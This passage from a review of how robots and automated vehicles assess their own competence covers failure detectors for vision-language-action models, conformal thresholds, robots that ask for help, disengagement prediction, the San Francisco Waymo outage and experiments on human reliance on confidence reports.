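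Pohland and Tomlin's score is the product of two probabilities, the one the classifier gives its label and the probability that the image is familiar, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the training images. To estimate the second, they train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly, so a large error suggests that the classifier is unreliable on that image. If the classifier gives its label a probability of 0.95 and the image has a 0.3 probability of being familiar, the score is about 0.29.

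They tested the method on three sets of images, each with one kind of scene missing from the training data. The table gives AUCs for separating correctly labelled images from unfamiliar ones, and from familiar images that the classifier mislabelled.

| Images (unfamiliar kind) | PaRCE, unfamiliar | Classifier's own probability, unfamiliar | PaRCE, ordinary mistakes | Classifier's own probability, ordinary mistakes |
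|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (with habitation) | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| German speed signs (20 km/h) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Park (around the pavilion) | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

PaRCE is very good at detecting unfamiliar scenes, but it never beats the classifier's own probability at detecting ordinary mistakes. In the park, it detects those mistakes little better than chance. A robot could reasonably use both scores.

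The tests used still images, so the results do not show how often a low score precedes a failed task. A robot can mislabel a distant sign and still reach its goal. But the score is a state-directed estimate, because it is about one of the system's current perceptions.

### Predicting a VLA's failure

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes VLA-TuG, one of the newest failure detectors for VLAs. VLA-TuG is a small network that reads the VLA's internal activity each time the VLA outputs a batch of commands. It combines each reading with earlier ones to produce a failure score, and it also predicts the kind of failure, such as a bad grasp.

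*SAFE* had already given reason to expect that one detector could work across many tasks. In plots of a VLA's internal activity, failing runs from different tasks clustered in the same region, which the paper calls the "failure zone". In one run, the activity moved into this region after the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE's detector learns from every moment of a failed run, including those after the mistake. Podolinsky and colleagues suspected that this teaches a detector to recognize runs that have already failed rather than runs that are about to fail. They therefore removed everything after the start of the failure from the training data. They used Gemini 3.5 Flash to find when the failure started in each video, so the reference failure times are another model's estimates.

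They measured early detection by plotting the share of failures caught before they happened against the share of successful runs that set off a false alarm. The score is the curve's average height over false-alarm rates from 0 to 40 per cent. A detector that raised alarms at random at the start of each run would score 20. The table compares VLA-TuG with SAFE and *FailureSpot* (2026), which gives each moment of a run its own failure score.

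| Tasks absent from training | VLA-TuG | SAFE (version with memory) | FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks, π0.5 model | 47.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Household tasks, GR00T model | 47.4 | 51.2 | 44.7 |
| New tasks | 40.2 | 40.4 | 20.4 |
| New combinations of familiar elements | 47.0 | 41.2 | 26.2 |
| Entirely new skills | 39.0 | 30.1 | 19.6 |
| Real robot | 25.8 | 25.1 | not tested |

VLA-TuG outperforms SAFE most on the π0.5 tasks and on new skills, but on the real robot both detectors score only slightly above 20. Neither has yet been shown to give much early warning of failure on a new physical task, whatever it learns about failure in simulation.

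### What an alarm means

SAFE sets its threshold only to limit false alarms, so a detector that never raised an alarm would meet its requirement. Podolinsky and colleagues also require a minimum rate of early detection. Their procedure tests possible thresholds on a separate set of runs and accepts one only if the data support both requirements with 90 per cent confidence. If none qualifies, the procedure returns no threshold, and the engineer learns that the detector isn't good enough for the job.

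VLA-TuG gave no threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 experiments, depending on the requirements. When it did give one, the false-alarm and detection limits both held on new runs of familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40 to 86 per cent of the experiments with a threshold, and the detection limit held in 57 to 90 per cent. A standard method that always gives a threshold met its false-alarm limit in at most 21 per cent of experiments on unfamiliar tasks. The comparison favours VLA-TuG because its percentages exclude the experiments in which it gave no threshold.

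Limits on both error rates also tell a supervisor how seriously to take an alarm. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, $\alpha$ the maximum false-alarm rate and $\beta$ the minimum detection rate, then

$$P(\text{failure} \mid \text{alarm}) \ge \frac{\pi\beta}{\pi\beta + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

As a robot improves, a larger share of its failure detector's alarms are false, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose the detector catches 60 per cent of failures and raises false alarms on 20 per cent of successes. If 30 per cent of runs fail, about 56 per cent of alarms are correct. If only 5 per cent fail, about 14 per cent are correct.

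An early alarm is useful only if someone or something can act on it. In one demonstration, the software paused a real robot arm that was about to miss a mushroom, moved it towards the mushroom and let the vision-language-action (VLA) model continue, and the grasp succeeded. Podolinsky and colleagues present such cases as illustrations and do not measure how often the corrections work.

### Learning only from successes

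*Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that failed runs are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. They also may not include the failures a robot encounters later. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. Its main version learns to convert observations from these runs into random noise of a standard size. An unusually large result means the new observation is unlike those from successful runs.

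But unfamiliar conditions do not always lead to failure. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, a robot that had learned to fold a flat towel was given a crumpled one with a spatula beside it. It usually failed but sometimes succeeded. The problem is worse for a VLA, which is valued mainly for its ability to attempt new tasks. In *SAFE*'s simulations, the FAIL-Detect score averaged an AUC of 0.80 on familiar tasks and 0.71 on new ones. The two versions of SAFE, which had learned from failures, reached 0.77 and 0.78 on new tasks.

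Several detectors from 2026 look for other signs of trouble without using failed runs. A VLA typically plans a batch of movements, carries out the first few and then plans again, so successive plans overlap. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) checks whether the overlapping parts agree and whether the network's internal activity resembles its activity on the training data. The perturbation method makes small changes to the network's weights and measures how much the planned movements change. A large change means the training data probably did not determine what the robot should do.

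*Coherent Moment Propagation* (2026) describes another way to estimate a trained policy's uncertainty. On nine simulated tasks, it classified 79.4 per cent of runs correctly. The researchers chose tasks on which the robot succeeded 30 to 70 per cent of the time, so always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct on 50 to 70 per cent of runs.

Most of these detectors set their threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that does not assume that the data follow a particular distribution. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (2026), for example, the researchers recorded the highest failure score in each of 19 successful runs and used the largest as the threshold. If a twentieth successful run comes from the same conditions, any of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a 1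 in 20 chance of exceeding the threshold.

The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is an average over all the sets of 19 runs the researchers might have collected. About one set in ten would produce a threshold with a false-alarm rate above 11 per cent. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026) omits the correction for small samples and therefore describes its error level as approximate.

### Confidence in the next movement

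Some VLAs already produce probabilities. OpenVLA, for example, divides each movement into seven parts, such as rotating the wrist or closing the gripper, and assigns a probability to every possible value of each part. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averaged the probabilities of the chosen values before the robot's first movement and used the result as an estimate of the chance that it would complete the task.

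The tests covered four VLAs in 22 combinations of model and simulated task set, with 500 runs in each. The expected calibration error ranged from 4.6 to 38.1 percentage points. The error was highest for OpenVLA on a set of long tasks, where it succeeded in 53 per cent of runs.

Zollo and Zemel conclude that VLAs can already provide informative confidence signals, but this looks optimistic given their Brier scores, where lower is better. In all 22 combinations, a constant forecast equal to the success rate would have scored better than the VLA's confidence. For OpenVLA on the long tasks, the constant would have scored 0.25, compared with 0.40 for the VLA's confidence. An engineer would have to estimate the success rate from trial runs, but that may be a better use of time than reading the network's probabilities.

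Zollo and Zemel tried two remedies. The first averages the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction, while the robot still follows the original. This reduced OpenVLA's calibration error on one task set from 8.8 to 5.3 points. It also improved most Brier scores, but only 3 of the 12 combinations tested beat the constant forecast, all narrowly. The second corrects the probabilities for each part of the movement separately, because the calibration error could be twice as large for one part as for another. This reduced the error by almost 20 per cent in some cases.

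Calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. This suggests that the probabilities measure how heavily the network weights its next movement against the alternatives, which is only indirectly related to whether the task will succeed. After a robot has knocked over a bottle, for example, the chance of success may be zero, but the network can still assign a high probability to its next movement.

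### Asking for help

A robot may be able to carry out several actions without knowing which one the user wants. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a language-model planner should ask for help.

Suppose somebody tells a robot to put the drink in the fridge, and the planner gives probabilities to four candidate actions:

| Action | Probability | Score (1 − probability) |
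|---|---|---|
| Put the cola can in the fridge | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Put the juice carton in the fridge | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Put the water bottle in the fridge | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Put the coffee mug in the fridge | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The engineers want the correct action to remain on the list at least 90 per cent of the time. They collect 19 earlier instructions for which they know the correct action, and calculate the score of each correct action. By the same reasoning as for the surgical robot, a new correct action has an 18 in 20 chance of scoring no higher than the 18th lowest of these scores. If that score is 0.70, the robot keeps every action that scores 0.70 or less. The cola and the juice remain, so the robot asks which one the person means. If only one action had remained, the robot would have acted without asking.

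The guarantee applies to all instructions taken together, so the error rate can be higher among those on which the robot acts alone. Suppose the robot asks for help with 60 per cent of instructions, and the correct action is always on the list when it does. All the errors, up to 10 per cent of the total, could then fall among the other 40 per cent, and the robot would be wrong a quarter of the time when it seemed sure. The guarantee also does not limit how often the robot asks. A planner that gave every action the same probability could meet the 90 per cent target by always asking.

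The guarantee requires new instructions to resemble those used for calibration, so it can fail if the robot moves to a home where people speak less precisely. It also fails if the correct action is often missing from the candidates. On longer tasks, the small risks at each step add up, but engineers can avoid this by calibrating on whole tasks. Even a correct choice leads to success only if the person answers correctly and the robot carries out the action without error.

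Later work addresses some of these gaps. Zollo and Zemel cite a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues that applies conformal prediction while a robot is still learning from a person. They also describe a 2026 system by Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy that distinguishes uncertainty about the instruction from uncertainty about the movement. The robot asks a question in the first case and requests help with the movement in the second. This is an improvement because telling a robot which can to pick up won't help if it cannot grasp either one.

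### What the methods need

| Method | Failed runs for training? | Access to the network? | Repeated sampling? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | No, random movements are enough | No, but it must be able to run the planner | Yes, many simulated runs |
| PaRCE | No | Output probabilities and network design | No |
| SAFE and VLA-TuG | Yes | Internal activity | No |
| FAIL-Detect, main version | No | No | No |
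| VLA-FAIL | No | Internal activity | No |
| Perturbation method | No | Weights | Yes, with altered weights |
| Movement probabilities | No | Output probabilities | Only when rewording instructions |
| KnowNo | No, but it needs examples with known correct actions | Action probabilities | No |

A company that buys a robot with a closed network can use few of these methods unless the manufacturer exposes the necessary signals. FAIL-Detect is the easiest to add from outside, but it is the worst at distinguishing a new task from a failing one.

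Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026), in *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, assessed 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. Even the best met only a fraction of them. The criteria cover overall readiness, including safety, speed and cost, so the results do not show how many of the models can assess themselves. Zollo and Zemel point out that current VLAs lack the flexible text interface of a chatbot and cannot be expected to answer questions about their confidence in a movement. For now, a supervisor usually has to get a confidence estimate from a separate program attached to the robot.

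## Evidence from vehicles and robots in service

Robots that work among people on streets and in buildings leave records of when they asked for help and when somebody took over from them, but these records are only indirect evidence of self-assessment. The CoBots, which fetched and delivered things in an office building, asked people to put objects in their baskets because they had no arms (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022, *Competence-Aware Systems*). A robot like this can ask at the right moment every time without estimating anything, because its designers knew the limit in advance, whereas estimation matters when the limit changes with the situation.

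### Learning how much autonomy to use

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that learns from people's responses how independently to act. The robot chooses one of four levels of autonomy for each action it plans. The table gives the costs from a later test with a simulated car.

| Level | What the person does | Cost to the person | Extra cost |
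|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Drives | 10 | None |
| Verified | Approves or rejects each action beforehand | 2 | 3 for a rejection |
| Supervised | Watches and can override | 1 | 10 for an override |
| Unsupervised | Nothing | 0 | None |

The planning model has three parts. The first describes the task as a Markov decision process, with costs to minimise instead of rewards to collect. The second lists the levels of autonomy and the situations in which the robot may use each one. The third predicts the probability that the person will approve, reject or override each action in each situation. In the tests, the robot starts by treating all responses as equally likely and updates the probabilities as responses come in.

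Basich and colleagues define the robot's competence for an action $a$ in a situation $s$ as the level of autonomy with the lowest expected total cost:

$$\chi(s,a) = \arg\min_{l}\; q(s, a, l; \lambda^H)$$

Here $q$ is the expected cost of taking the action at level $l$ and continuing optimally, and $\lambda^H$ is the true probability distribution of the person's responses.

Suppose the car in the table wants to turn left, and the person overrides it 30 per cent of the time. If the costs add up, trying the turn under supervision has an expected cost of 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, while handing over has a cost of 10. Handing over has the lower cost only when the chance of an override exceeds 90 per cent. With these costs, supervised driving can therefore count as the car's competence even if the person overrides it 80 per cent of the time.

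Basich and colleagues stress that competence in this sense is a property of the robot and the person together, so a robot with a nervous supervisor is less competent than an identical robot with a relaxed one. The definition avoids an arbitrary threshold for "good enough", but the result is not an estimate of what the robot can do.

### When the learning converges

A robot that could raise its own level of autonomy freely might try something dangerous. Basich and colleagues therefore make it ask permission before it uses a new level, and it can ask only for a level next to one it already has. They prove that the robot will eventually settle on the lowest-cost level in every situation, whatever it first assumed about the person, under these conditions:

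- The person responds to the same situation in the same way, apart from occasional errors.
- The person's pattern of responses does not change over time.
- The robot keeps encountering every combination of situation and action.
- The person is willing to permit every level on the way to the best one.

The third condition is hard to meet on real roads, where a car may encounter black ice only once a winter. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the supervisor is right. If a supervisor wrongly believes that a delivery robot can cross a busy road alone, the robot will converge on crossing it alone. Basich and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows enough to stop any action the robot can't perform.

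In simulation, a campus delivery robot asked for approval for 45.8 per cent of its actions on its first run. By episode 150, after about 275 responses, it no longer asked for approval, taking 87.5 per cent of its actions unsupervised and leaving the rest to a person. With a different delivery each time, the robot needed about 375 responses, but it then chose the best level of autonomy almost everywhere on the campus, including for deliveries it had never made.

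The 2022 paper tested a simulated car on a map of Amherst, Massachusetts, with four simulated passengers who differed in how consistently they responded. With each passenger, the car found the best level in every situation it could reach, but a passenger who was consistent 80 per cent of the time had to respond about twice as often as a more consistent one. The car also learned to avoid the town centre and the university, where it would have needed more help.

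These results show that the method learns a person's responses efficiently. The designers gave the car the correct success probabilities for every manoeuvre at the start, so the results don't show whether it can discover its own limits.

### When the person's reasons are invisible

A person's consistent responses can look random to a robot that lacks the relevant information. Suppose a person lets a robot open light doors but not heavy ones, and the robot's model does not include door size. The robot sees approval half the time. In *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy*, Basich, Svegliato and colleagues (2020) have the robot look for situations in which it cannot predict the response. It then searches its unused sensor data for a feature that correlates with the responses, and adds that feature to the model if the predictions improve.

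On a simulated campus with varying deliveries, this robot eventually chose the best level in nearly every situation. A robot with a fixed model improved by only a few percentage points and kept asking for help at the same rate.

Predicting the person better may still provide little information about the robot. One simulated passenger in the 2022 paper takes over in snow and on rainy nights, although the weather doesn't affect the car. Another takes over when a vehicle is waiting behind, out of embarrassment at holding up other drivers. A car that learns these habits will hand over control at the right moments for that passenger, but not because it has reached its own limits.

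The only data from a real vehicle in this work are overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype. Basich and colleagues correlated the overrides with 11 features of the situation, and the correlations differed substantially between the two drivers. For one type of override, the correlation with the same feature was −0.17 for the first driver and −0.55 for the second. They write that no correlation exceeds 0.4 in size, but their table contains two that do. No published test yet shows a competence-aware car learning from ordinary passengers in traffic.

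### Predicting disengagements

A disengagement occurs when an automated car hands control to a person or a person takes it. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022) uses recordings of disengagements to train a separate program that warns of the next one. The recordings come from six months of test drives by BMW development cars on city streets and highways around Munich, in sunshine, rain, snow and fog.

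Kuhn extracted the ten seconds of driving before each of 2,549 disengagements. He added the same number of ten-second sequences from drives without a disengagement, making about 14 hours in all. He trained neural networks to tell the two kinds apart using the car's motion, its planned path or its camera images. Their accuracy was 78.8 per cent with motion data, 79.6 per cent with planned paths and 85.1 per cent with images. Averaged over all warning times, a combination of the three reached 89.1 per cent. Seven seconds ahead, the combination detected more than 86 per cent of disengagements, with false alarms on fewer than 15 per cent of the other sequences. *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022), by Kuhn's group, reports a false-alarm rate of 20 per cent for an earlier version that did not use planned paths.

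The false-alarm rate matters more on the road than in this test, where half the sequences end in a disengagement. Suppose a car disengages once an hour, and the program makes one forecast for every ten seconds of driving. With a false-alarm rate of 15 per cent, it would raise about 54 false alarms an hour. Only about one warning in 64 would be correct, so a driver would soon ignore the warnings. The program could still be useful for triggering a mild response, such as slowing down slightly.

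Seven seconds may also be too short. Kuhn cites evidence that a driver who has not been watching the road can need up to half a minute to regain control. A safety driver with both hands near the wheel needs much less time.

Some of the accuracy may come from recognising difficult places. The cars drove considerably faster in the undisturbed sequences, and the image-based network learned to identify scenes such as crowded intersections. This is useful, but a map of past disengagements might provide much of the same information.

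Kuhn also describes work by Fridman and colleagues, who predicted disengagements of Tesla's Autopilot five seconds ahead with 90 per cent accuracy. They trained a second network to steer and treated differences between its steering and the Tesla's as a warning sign. Neither method needs access to the car's own estimates. Eckehard Steinbach, who supervised Kuhn's work at the Technical University of Munich, presents this as an advantage in the university's *AI recognizes potentially critical traffic situations seven seconds in advance*, saying "we completely ignore what the car thinks".

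### What a disengagement measures

Kuhn counts every disengagement as a failure but acknowledges that many would not have ended in a crash. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), simulations of takeovers by Google and Waymo test drivers suggested that about one in five would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. The rest may have prevented illegal or frightening manoeuvres, or nothing. *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) quotes a Tesla driver who sometimes took over during left turns across traffic, "just not willing to find out" what the car would do.

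It therefore matters who ended the automated driving. If the car handed over, its software had detected a problem, but if the driver took over, the software may have missed a problem or there may have been none. Published figures on how often each happens conflict. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites a study in which test drivers initiated 80 per cent of disengagements, while *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a California sample in which people initiated 25 per cent. Differences between companies could explain some of this gap. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), which analyses more than 2,500 disengagements from 2021, found that the descriptions were often ambiguous because companies give different amounts of detail.

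A falling number of disengagements is also hard to interpret. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that as the automation improves, drivers probably become worse at stepping in when they need to. Fewer disengagements could then mean better software, less attentive drivers or both.

### The San Francisco power cut

Driverless taxis request help remotely, and many did so at once during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that the cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and that videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

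Waymo explained the cause three days later in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends its choice to a person for confirmation first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and these requests came in faster than people could answer them. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited. Waymo eventually paused the service and directed its cars to pull over.

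Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose a team can answer 20 requests a minute and normally gets 15. If a power cut raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After 15 minutes, 300 cars are waiting, and the last in line will wait another 15 minutes. The waiting cars also block one another. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing them may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

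Each request may have been sensible on its own, since a short wait does little harm compared with a collision. But the length of the wait depends on how many other cars are also asking for help. Basich's model includes a penalty for time spent waiting for a remote operator, but the penalty depends only on the car's own situation. A car using that model would have kept asking unless its designers had included the length of the queue.

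Waymo wrote that it introduced the confirmation checks out of caution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Its main fix was to give the cars information about outages so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". This suggests that the company considered many of the requests unnecessary, but its account omits the number of requests and how often the human changed the car's decision.

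The service has since grown. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports the state regulator's figure of 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day. If only one ride in a hundred led to a request, people would have to answer about 510 requests a day, and another citywide failure could bring far more in an hour.

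### Needed and unneeded requests

Later problems were of the opposite kind, with cars going ahead where they should have stopped. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that Waymo had to stop driving on the state's freeways in November 2026 after incidents in construction zones on Highway 101. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company then recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had not stayed stopped when police signalled by hand. A lower threshold for requesting assistance would have helped only if the cars' software had detected some uncertainty.

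A log of requests can show how often cars request help, how long they wait and how much staff time the answers take. To tell whether a request reflected a real limit in the car's ability, the company would also need to know what the car would have done without an answer. It could record the car's intended action before the operator replies, then replay the scene in a simulator, as researchers did with the test drivers' takeovers.

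A car's requests for help can be useful even if the operator usually agrees with its choice. If a car asks whenever it is 95 per cent sure of its choice, and its estimates are calibrated, the operator should agree 19 times in 20. Whether preventing the one mistake justifies the other 19 delays depends on how serious the mistake would have been. A threshold set in normal traffic may be wrong during a power cut, much as KnowNo's guarantee can fail when instructions no longer resemble the ones used to calibrate it.

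The log also omits every mistake the car made without requesting help. To estimate how common these mistakes are, the company would have to review a random sample of moments when the car drove without help.

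## Do people decide better when the robot reports its confidence?

Suppose 100 doughnut runs are waiting for approval, and 80 would succeed. A dispatcher who approves them all gets 80 deliveries and 20 captures. If an alarming confidence report leads her to cancel 40 runs at random, she can expect 48 deliveries and 12 captures. Captures fall by 40 per cent, even though the report contained no information about which runs were dangerous.

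Researchers therefore count two kinds of mistake, and a good confidence report should reduce both. Over-reliance means letting a machine go ahead when it will fail, and under-reliance means stopping it or taking over when it would have succeeded. Cancelling at random cuts the dispatcher's over-reliance from 20 runs to 12 but raises her under-reliance from 0 to 32.

Published rates of over-reliance are hard to compare because researchers define the term differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a study of people who get advice from an AI, measures it as the share of wrong AI answers that people switch to. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), on teams answering quiz questions with AI help, counts only cases in which people gave up a right answer. Someone who swaps one wrong answer for another has over-relied only under the first definition.

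### Driving the robot or letting it drive

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) ran the most detailed robot experiment, reported in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. They recruited 155 people online to move a simulated robot across a grid 31 squares long and 8 wide. Participants could switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Driving into a crater ended the task. Debris could knock the robot onto a neighbouring square, but only under automatic control. The map showed hazards near the robot and in places it had already explored, and the rest was dark.

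In some tasks, a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal" appeared above the map. The software had simulated the task 100 times, calculated an outcome assessment and converted it into one of five labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

Conlon and colleagues varied both how the robot drove and what it reported. Some participants had a robot that followed its computed policy, while others had one that chose its action at random half the time. Some saw informed reports, while others saw a label picked at random to simulate a robot that assesses itself poorly. Every participant also did a set of tasks without reports. Participants did not know which kind of robot or report they had.

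Every task ended in success, failure or an abort, which participants could choose at any time. Conlon and colleagues compared these outcomes with a chi-square test and gave the size of each effect as Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1. When a test compares two groups, V follows directly from the chi-square value and the number of tasks $N$:

$$V = \sqrt{\chi^2 / N}$$

| Comparison | Tasks | Chi-square | Printed V | V from the formula |
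|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good driving against partly random driving | 1237 | 164.0 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Informed report against no report | 904 | 19.8 | 0.22 | 0.15 |

The paper's effect size for the robot's confidence reports is too large. A Cramér's V of 0.22 on 904 tasks would require a chi-square of about 44. The correct value is 0.15, which is closer to what statisticians usually call a small effect than to the "moderate" effect the paper claims. The quality of the driving had more than twice as large an effect as the reports.

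The effect is probably real, though. The test assumes that the 904 tasks were independent, which they were not, because each person did about eight of them. But the result would still be significant even if this reduced the effective number of tasks to a third.

### Fewer failures, more aborted tasks

Participants failed less often with informed reports than with no reports, but they also aborted more tasks. An aborted task can't fail, so some of the reduction in failures may come from aborting more often, which would reduce failures even if the tasks were chosen at random. The chi-square test covers successes, failures and aborted tasks together, so it does not show whether successes increased.

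The bonus payments may have encouraged people to abort. Participants started each task with 5 points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort, and 0.1 for each move they made by hand. If the goal was 30 squares away, steering the whole way by hand left at most 2 points, the same as aborting at once. A participant who read "very bad confidence" therefore had little financial reason to steer by hand. People might respond differently to the same report in a search for survivors, where giving up can mean that someone dies.

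Conlon and colleagues left the tasks with random reports, about 330 of them, out of this test. That is a serious gap, because any message about confidence, even a meaningless one, might make people more careful. The test shows that informed reports were better than no reports, but not that people benefited from the information in them.

The informed reports were also too optimistic for the robots that acted at random half the time because, according to the paper's description, the simulations assumed that the robot would follow its policy. The paper does not give separate results for informed reports from the two kinds of robot, so accurate reports might have helped more than the average suggests.

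### How much driving people handed over

To see whether the reports changed what people did, Conlon and colleagues counted the moves made by the robot and by the participant:

$$\text{control proportion} = \frac{a_{\text{robot}} - a_{\text{participant}}}{a_{\text{robot}} + a_{\text{participant}}}$$

The result is 1 if the robot made every move and −1 if the participant did. With 24 automatic moves and 6 by hand, it is (24 − 6)/30, or 0.6.

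People drove significantly more by hand after a report of bad or very bad confidence than after a good or very good one. But they tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A randomly chosen report has a 40 per cent chance of being "good" or "very good" however dangerous the map is, so someone who follows it will over-rely on the robot on hard maps and under-rely on it on easy ones.

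Participants still used automatic control on some tasks with poor reports, and Conlon and colleagues suggest looking for a bias towards automation. The scoring is a simpler possible explanation. Automatic control was worth more on average than the 2 points for aborting whenever the robot's chance of success was above 40 per cent (0.4 × 5 = 2), and participants could not tell from the labels whether it was.

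Conlon and colleagues treat control proportion as an objective measure of trust, but it does not show whether people took over at the right moments. A participant who steers three moves and leaves the other 27 to the robot scores 0.8, whether they use those three moves to steer around a crater or to cross open ground and leave the crater to the robot.

### Approving or cancelling a delivery

In an earlier experiment, Israelsen and colleagues recruited 255 people online to act as the dispatcher. The participants saw random maps from the doughnut problem, with the truck, the gang and the destination in different positions, and had to approve or cancel each run. Different groups saw a description in words of the outcome assessment, the solver quality, both or neither. Successful deliveries earned money, captures carried a heavy penalty, and cancellations carried a light one.

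The group that saw both reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, including the one that saw only outcome assessment. This suggests that reporting solver quality also helped. Israelsen and colleagues do not give the group averages or the size of the difference in their account, so the gain could be trivial or substantial.

The benefit of reporting solver quality is surprising, because the outcome assessment already reflects any harm done by a poor solver, and these supervisors could only approve or cancel a run. Outcome assessment may be a poor guide to the probability of success, in which case a second score would have helped people sort the runs. Alternatively, people may have acted more decisively when the two reports agreed.

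Agreement can mislead people, as it did the quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel*. Overall, the teams missed 3.9 per cent of their chances to benefit from correct AI advice, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one 1.7 per cent of the time. When one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, they missed 64.5 per cent of their chances to benefit. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, teams abandoned correct answers more than 10 per cent of the time. FaMSeC's two scores are especially likely to agree for a bad reason, because both usually depend on the same model of the roads and the gang.

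The number of completed deliveries is also an incomplete measure of good decisions. A supervisor who approves every run maximizes both deliveries and captures. The payments took captures into account, so average earnings would be a better way to compare the groups.

Suppose a delivery earns 1 point, a capture loses 3 and a cancellation loses 0.5. If $p$ is the chance of success, approving a run has an expected value of $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$, which is higher than the −0.5 from cancelling when $p$ exceeds 0.625. The supervisor therefore needs to know whether the chance of success is above 62.5 per cent, and she cannot tell that from a report of "good confidence".

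### Good and bad self-assessment at equal accuracy

An experiment on the quality of self-assessment should keep the machine's performance constant. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, did this with image classifiers instead of robots. Sixteen engineers and scientists at HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, each worked with two classifiers that both labelled 80 per cent of the images correctly. One classifier used the probability it assigned to its label as its confidence. The other got its confidence from an additional neural network trained to predict whether the label was right.

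For each of 50 images, the classifier displayed either "I Need Assistance" or "I Do Not Need Assistance". The participant had five seconds to decide whether to step in and type a label. Afterwards, the screen showed the classifier's label and confidence, and the participant rated how much they trusted the classifier so far.

The first eight participants produced these averages, with the percentages worked out from the classifiers' 40 correct and 10 incorrect labels:

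| | Trained self-assessment | Label probability |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in when the classifier was right (under-reliance) | 4.1 of 40 (10%) | 9.4 of 40 (23%) |
| Let a wrong label stand (over-reliance) | 2.4 of 10 (24%) | 4.8 of 10 (48%) |
| Accuracy of the team | 95% | 90% |

Better self-assessment roughly halved both kinds of mistake, which cancelling at random could not have done. The second group of eight gave similar results under a different rule for requesting help. These results are the clearest evidence that people benefit from the accuracy of a self-assessment, not just from receiving one.

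This result comes from an easy task, however. Nearly all of the team's remaining errors were wrong labels that participants let stand, so participants must have labelled almost every image correctly when they stepped in. They could have done the whole job well without the machine, and its requests for help mainly saved them effort. A dispatcher, by contrast, cannot drive every truck and may not know a better route when a truck requests help. All the participants also had experience with AI.

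The rule for requesting help also had an effect. In the first round, the classifier asked for help whenever its confidence was below a threshold, which started at 50 per cent. The threshold fell by five points if the participant ignored a request and rose by five if they stepped in unasked. In the second round, a neural network decided when to ask by predicting whether the person would help. Like the car that learned its passengers' habits, the classifier could then avoid asking a person who rarely helped, even when it needed help.

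### Whether reports increase trust

Participants said they trusted the classifier with trained self-assessment about 34 per cent more in the first round and 52 per cent more in the second. Neither round included a classifier that gave no reports, so the difference could mean that good reports raised trust, that bad ones lowered it, or both. Warmsley and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ingram and colleagues, in which showing people a classifier's label probabilities did not increase their trust.

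In the grid experiment, informed reports did not significantly increase trust compared with no reports. On one-tailed tests, the p-value was 0.06 for ratings of the robot's capability and 0.25 for its reliability. Conlon and colleagues also seem to have counted the same answers several times, which makes significant results easier to get. The 155 people answered after two groups of tasks, giving at most 310 sets of answers, but the tests had about 599 degrees of freedom, which should be fewer than the sets of answers. Conlon and colleagues nevertheless mention small increases in trust in the paper's abstract.

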